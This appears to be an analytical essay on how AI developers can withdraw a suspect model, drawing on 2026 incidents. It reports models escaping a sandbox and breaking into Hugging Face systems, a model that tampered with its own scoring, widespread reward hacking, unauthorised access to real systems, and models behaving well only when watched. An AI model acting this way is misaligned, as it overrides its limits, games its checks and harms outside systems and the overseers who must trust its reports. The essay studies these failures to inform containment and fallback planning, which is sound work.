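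Anthropic describes a small step of this kind in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). The company writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine and had made developers more productive. This matches the pattern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but a company can revoke a permission much more easily than a society can reverse its reliance on AI. The argument about security is also easier to test, because it concerns a particular system and a decision that particular managers would have to make.

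### How OpenAI withdrew a suspect model

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in July 2026. During security tests, its models escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its models might be involved. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the research model's family and locked away the weights (the trained parameters). Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another, little-used version that the earlier search had missed.

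OpenAI gave up a highly capable model within days, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes withdrawal impossible. But the model was a prototype that OpenAI had not planned to release and was not using for security. OpenAI kept its other models and used them to search its critical systems for vulnerabilities. The case is therefore little evidence of what a company would do if it normally used the suspect model for that search.

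OpenAI reacted more slowly before the break-in. On 27 June an alert led staff to unusual activity in a test, and the team on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of an internal service that the tests used. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July, one day before the models got out. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood how significant the activity was, and OpenAI does not attribute the slow response to dependence. A developer can keep a dangerous system running because it misreads the warnings, before anyone has weighed the drawbacks of stopping.

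### Faults that related models share

Models from one developer can share a fault because they learn from the same training tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then still in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had learned the habit from other tasks that did mention a reviewer, and any model trained on those tasks might learn it too.

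In a later, more serious experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on, all taken from its real training collection. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour well beyond those tasks. But several of Anthropic's public models went through the same simulations, and none behaved as badly. Related models therefore do not necessarily share a fault to the same degree, though a developer can confirm this only for faults it knows how to test for.

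A developer can avoid a recent fault by going back to an older model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, restarting training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before the fault appeared. It lost only three days of training because its staff noticed the problem quickly. If a fault enters in January and staff discover it in September, every model trained in between may have it, and the developer has to go back to the previous year's models.

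An older or smaller model may also be much weaker. Most users could fall back to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 without much trouble, but a company guarding itself against skilled attackers can less easily accept a weaker model. In a later comparison, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the security tests it reported.

Another supplier's model is less likely to have the same hidden fault, because it learned from different tasks. But some weaknesses are common to the whole industry, and changing suppliers would not remove them. OpenAI writes that all current leading language models engage in reward hacking, earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A developer that switched would also have to show its code and security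 records to a competitor, which it might be even less willing to do during an emergency.

### Rechecking the work of a suspect model

Switching off a model does not undo its past work. Anthropic's April risk update lists hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data among the ways an unsafe model could help later models. Either could remain in place long after the developer withdrew the model.

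A case at Anthropic shows how large such a review can be. For about a year, some 50,000 contractors could use its models with the biological weapons filters switched off, and a configuration error prevented suspicious requests from being recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. At one minute for each of the 133 million exchanges, human reviewers would have needed about 2.2 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of full-time work. Anthropic was looking for misuse by people rather than sabotage by a model, but in either case a review of this size is practical only with another model's help.

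The reviewing model may miss the same things as the suspect one. Suppose the suspect model let through 10 hidden flaws and the new reviewer normally catches 90 percent of flaws. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, about one flaw remains. But if six of the 10 got through because of a weakness both models share, the reviewer misses all six and catches 90 percent of the other four, leaving 6.4 on average. The developer would get a reassuring report even though most of the flaws remained.

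Ordinary software checks, such as tests and firewalls, do not share the model's weaknesses. A firewall blocks traffic whatever the model recommends. In 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and made internal services verify one another's identity. These measures limit what an intruder or a faulty model can do, even when the model is off. They are the best available response because they also reduce the harm from undiscovered flaws.

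Tests do not replace a reviewer, because a test finds only the kind of error its author thought of, and a carefully hidden flaw can pass every test. If the suspect model also wrote the tests, someone has to check those too.

People can take over some of the work for a while. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It had capable staff to reassign and was willing to delay product work to do so. But those engineers had their AI tools, and human judgment was not always better than automated judgment. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks.

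After withdrawing a model, a developer would probably have to recheck the most dangerous code first, such as the code that controls access to model weights and training data. The developer can do this much faster if it has kept a record of which models wrote and approved each change.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best real-world test of an open-weight fallback. Its security staff first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models, but the suppliers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the model helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

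At the time, Hugging Face did not know that the attacker was a set of OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI had not released. A freely available model was therefore good enough to analyse an attack by a considerably stronger one. But the staff used it to examine records after the break-in, not to keep the attacker out.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and approve such a model before an emergency. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders cannot work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code. His company benefits when people use open models, but its own experience supports his claim.

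How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with earlier closed models in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for security. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measured general ability, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results.

| Measurement | Best open-weight model | Months behind |
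|---|---|---|
| Short security tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Long simulated network attacks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Security ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

For a security role, six or seven months is the more relevant figure. Even that may be too low for a developer that uses an unreleased model such as Model 2, because these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions.

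A lag in months is also a poor measure of lost capability. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in security ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model six months behind the leader may be almost as good in a quiet period and far worse after such a jump. If AI development speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger gap. AISI's tests also measured how well models attack simulated networks that nobody is defending. A model could do badly on those tests and still be good at reading alerts or reviewing code.

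The best open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). An AI developer has those chips, but a hospital or a small security company would have to use a smaller, weaker model.

### What attackers keep

Attackers can keep and use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A defender who works more slowly during a withdrawal gives attackers more time to develop such attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances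 Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that the authorities can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

Attackers keep their AI when a defender withdraws its own, but that doesn't mean the defender always needs the best model. Against attackers who use open-weight models, a defender with the same model has comparable tools. It also knows its own systems and can close them off, although it has to find more of the flaws than the attacker does. Falling back on an open-weight model is much less adequate against a state, or anyone else with access to a leading model.

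Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes people who misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. A supplier can close the accounts of people who misuse its models, but it has to detect the misuse first. If the suspect model helps with detection, withdrawing it could make misuse harder to find.

### Partial withdrawal and competition

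A developer can withdraw a model from some security roles and keep it in others. It could stop a suspect model from approving code but let it continue to suggest repairs, which people or another model would check. OpenAI now decides separately for each kind of work whether its withdrawn models may return, and under what restrictions. In its experiments, a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Behaviour can differ greatly between settings, which is a good reason to judge each role separately.

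Partial withdrawal works less well if the developer suspects that the model behaves properly only when it is being watched, because good behaviour in a restricted role would then be weak evidence that the model was safe. Partial withdrawal also fails if no part of the role is harmless, since even a model that only raises alarms can do damage by not raising one.

Competition has not prevented limited pauses. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In April it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks, and restored those only after fixing them. But a company can plan around a month's delay to part of its research. Losing its main defence for a month could do much more harm, and no developer is known to have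 tried going without one for that long.

Anthropic thinks companies need help to stop, and it supports a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. This would reduce what a company loses by stopping first, but it would not protect the company from attackers while its AI defence was off, so the company would still need a fallback.

A developer could test now how well it would find security flaws without its usual model. It could plant a few hundred harmless flaws in copies of its code and have the usual model, the fallback and a team of people each look for them. If the fallback found 80 percent of what the usual model found, managers would know roughly how much capability they would lose by withdrawing the usual model. Without such a test they have to guess, and under pressure they may overestimate the loss.

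### Keeping the weights of retired models

Suspicion is often mistaken, so the harm done by a false alarm matters. A developer that keeps a withdrawn model's weights can load them again if the model turns out to be safe. If it deletes them, it cannot get exactly the same model back, even by repeating the training. In the earlier example, permanent withdrawal meant a loss of 60, and managers acted only when they thought the model more than 60 percent likely to be unsafe. If they could instead suspend the model for a few weeks at a loss of 15, they would act when that likelihood exceeded 15 percent. Keeping the weights therefore makes it easier to withdraw a model while the evidence is still uncertain.

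In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly so that it could make past models available again. The commitment would cover a model like Model 2 if Anthropic used it heavily enough internally. OpenAI took a similar approach in July when it moved the suspect models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

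Investigators also need the weights. Anthropic reran its models with small changes to the test and examined their internal states to find out why the models had entered real systems. It could not have done either if the weights had been deleted. Investigators can also use the results to decide which related models to check for the same fault.

The developer has to protect stored weights, since a thief who copied them would have a capable model without its safeguards. It also has to keep the prompts, connections and chips that the model needs, because the weights are only part of a working defence. After a year in storage the model would be outdated, and the developer would have to test it again before relying on it.
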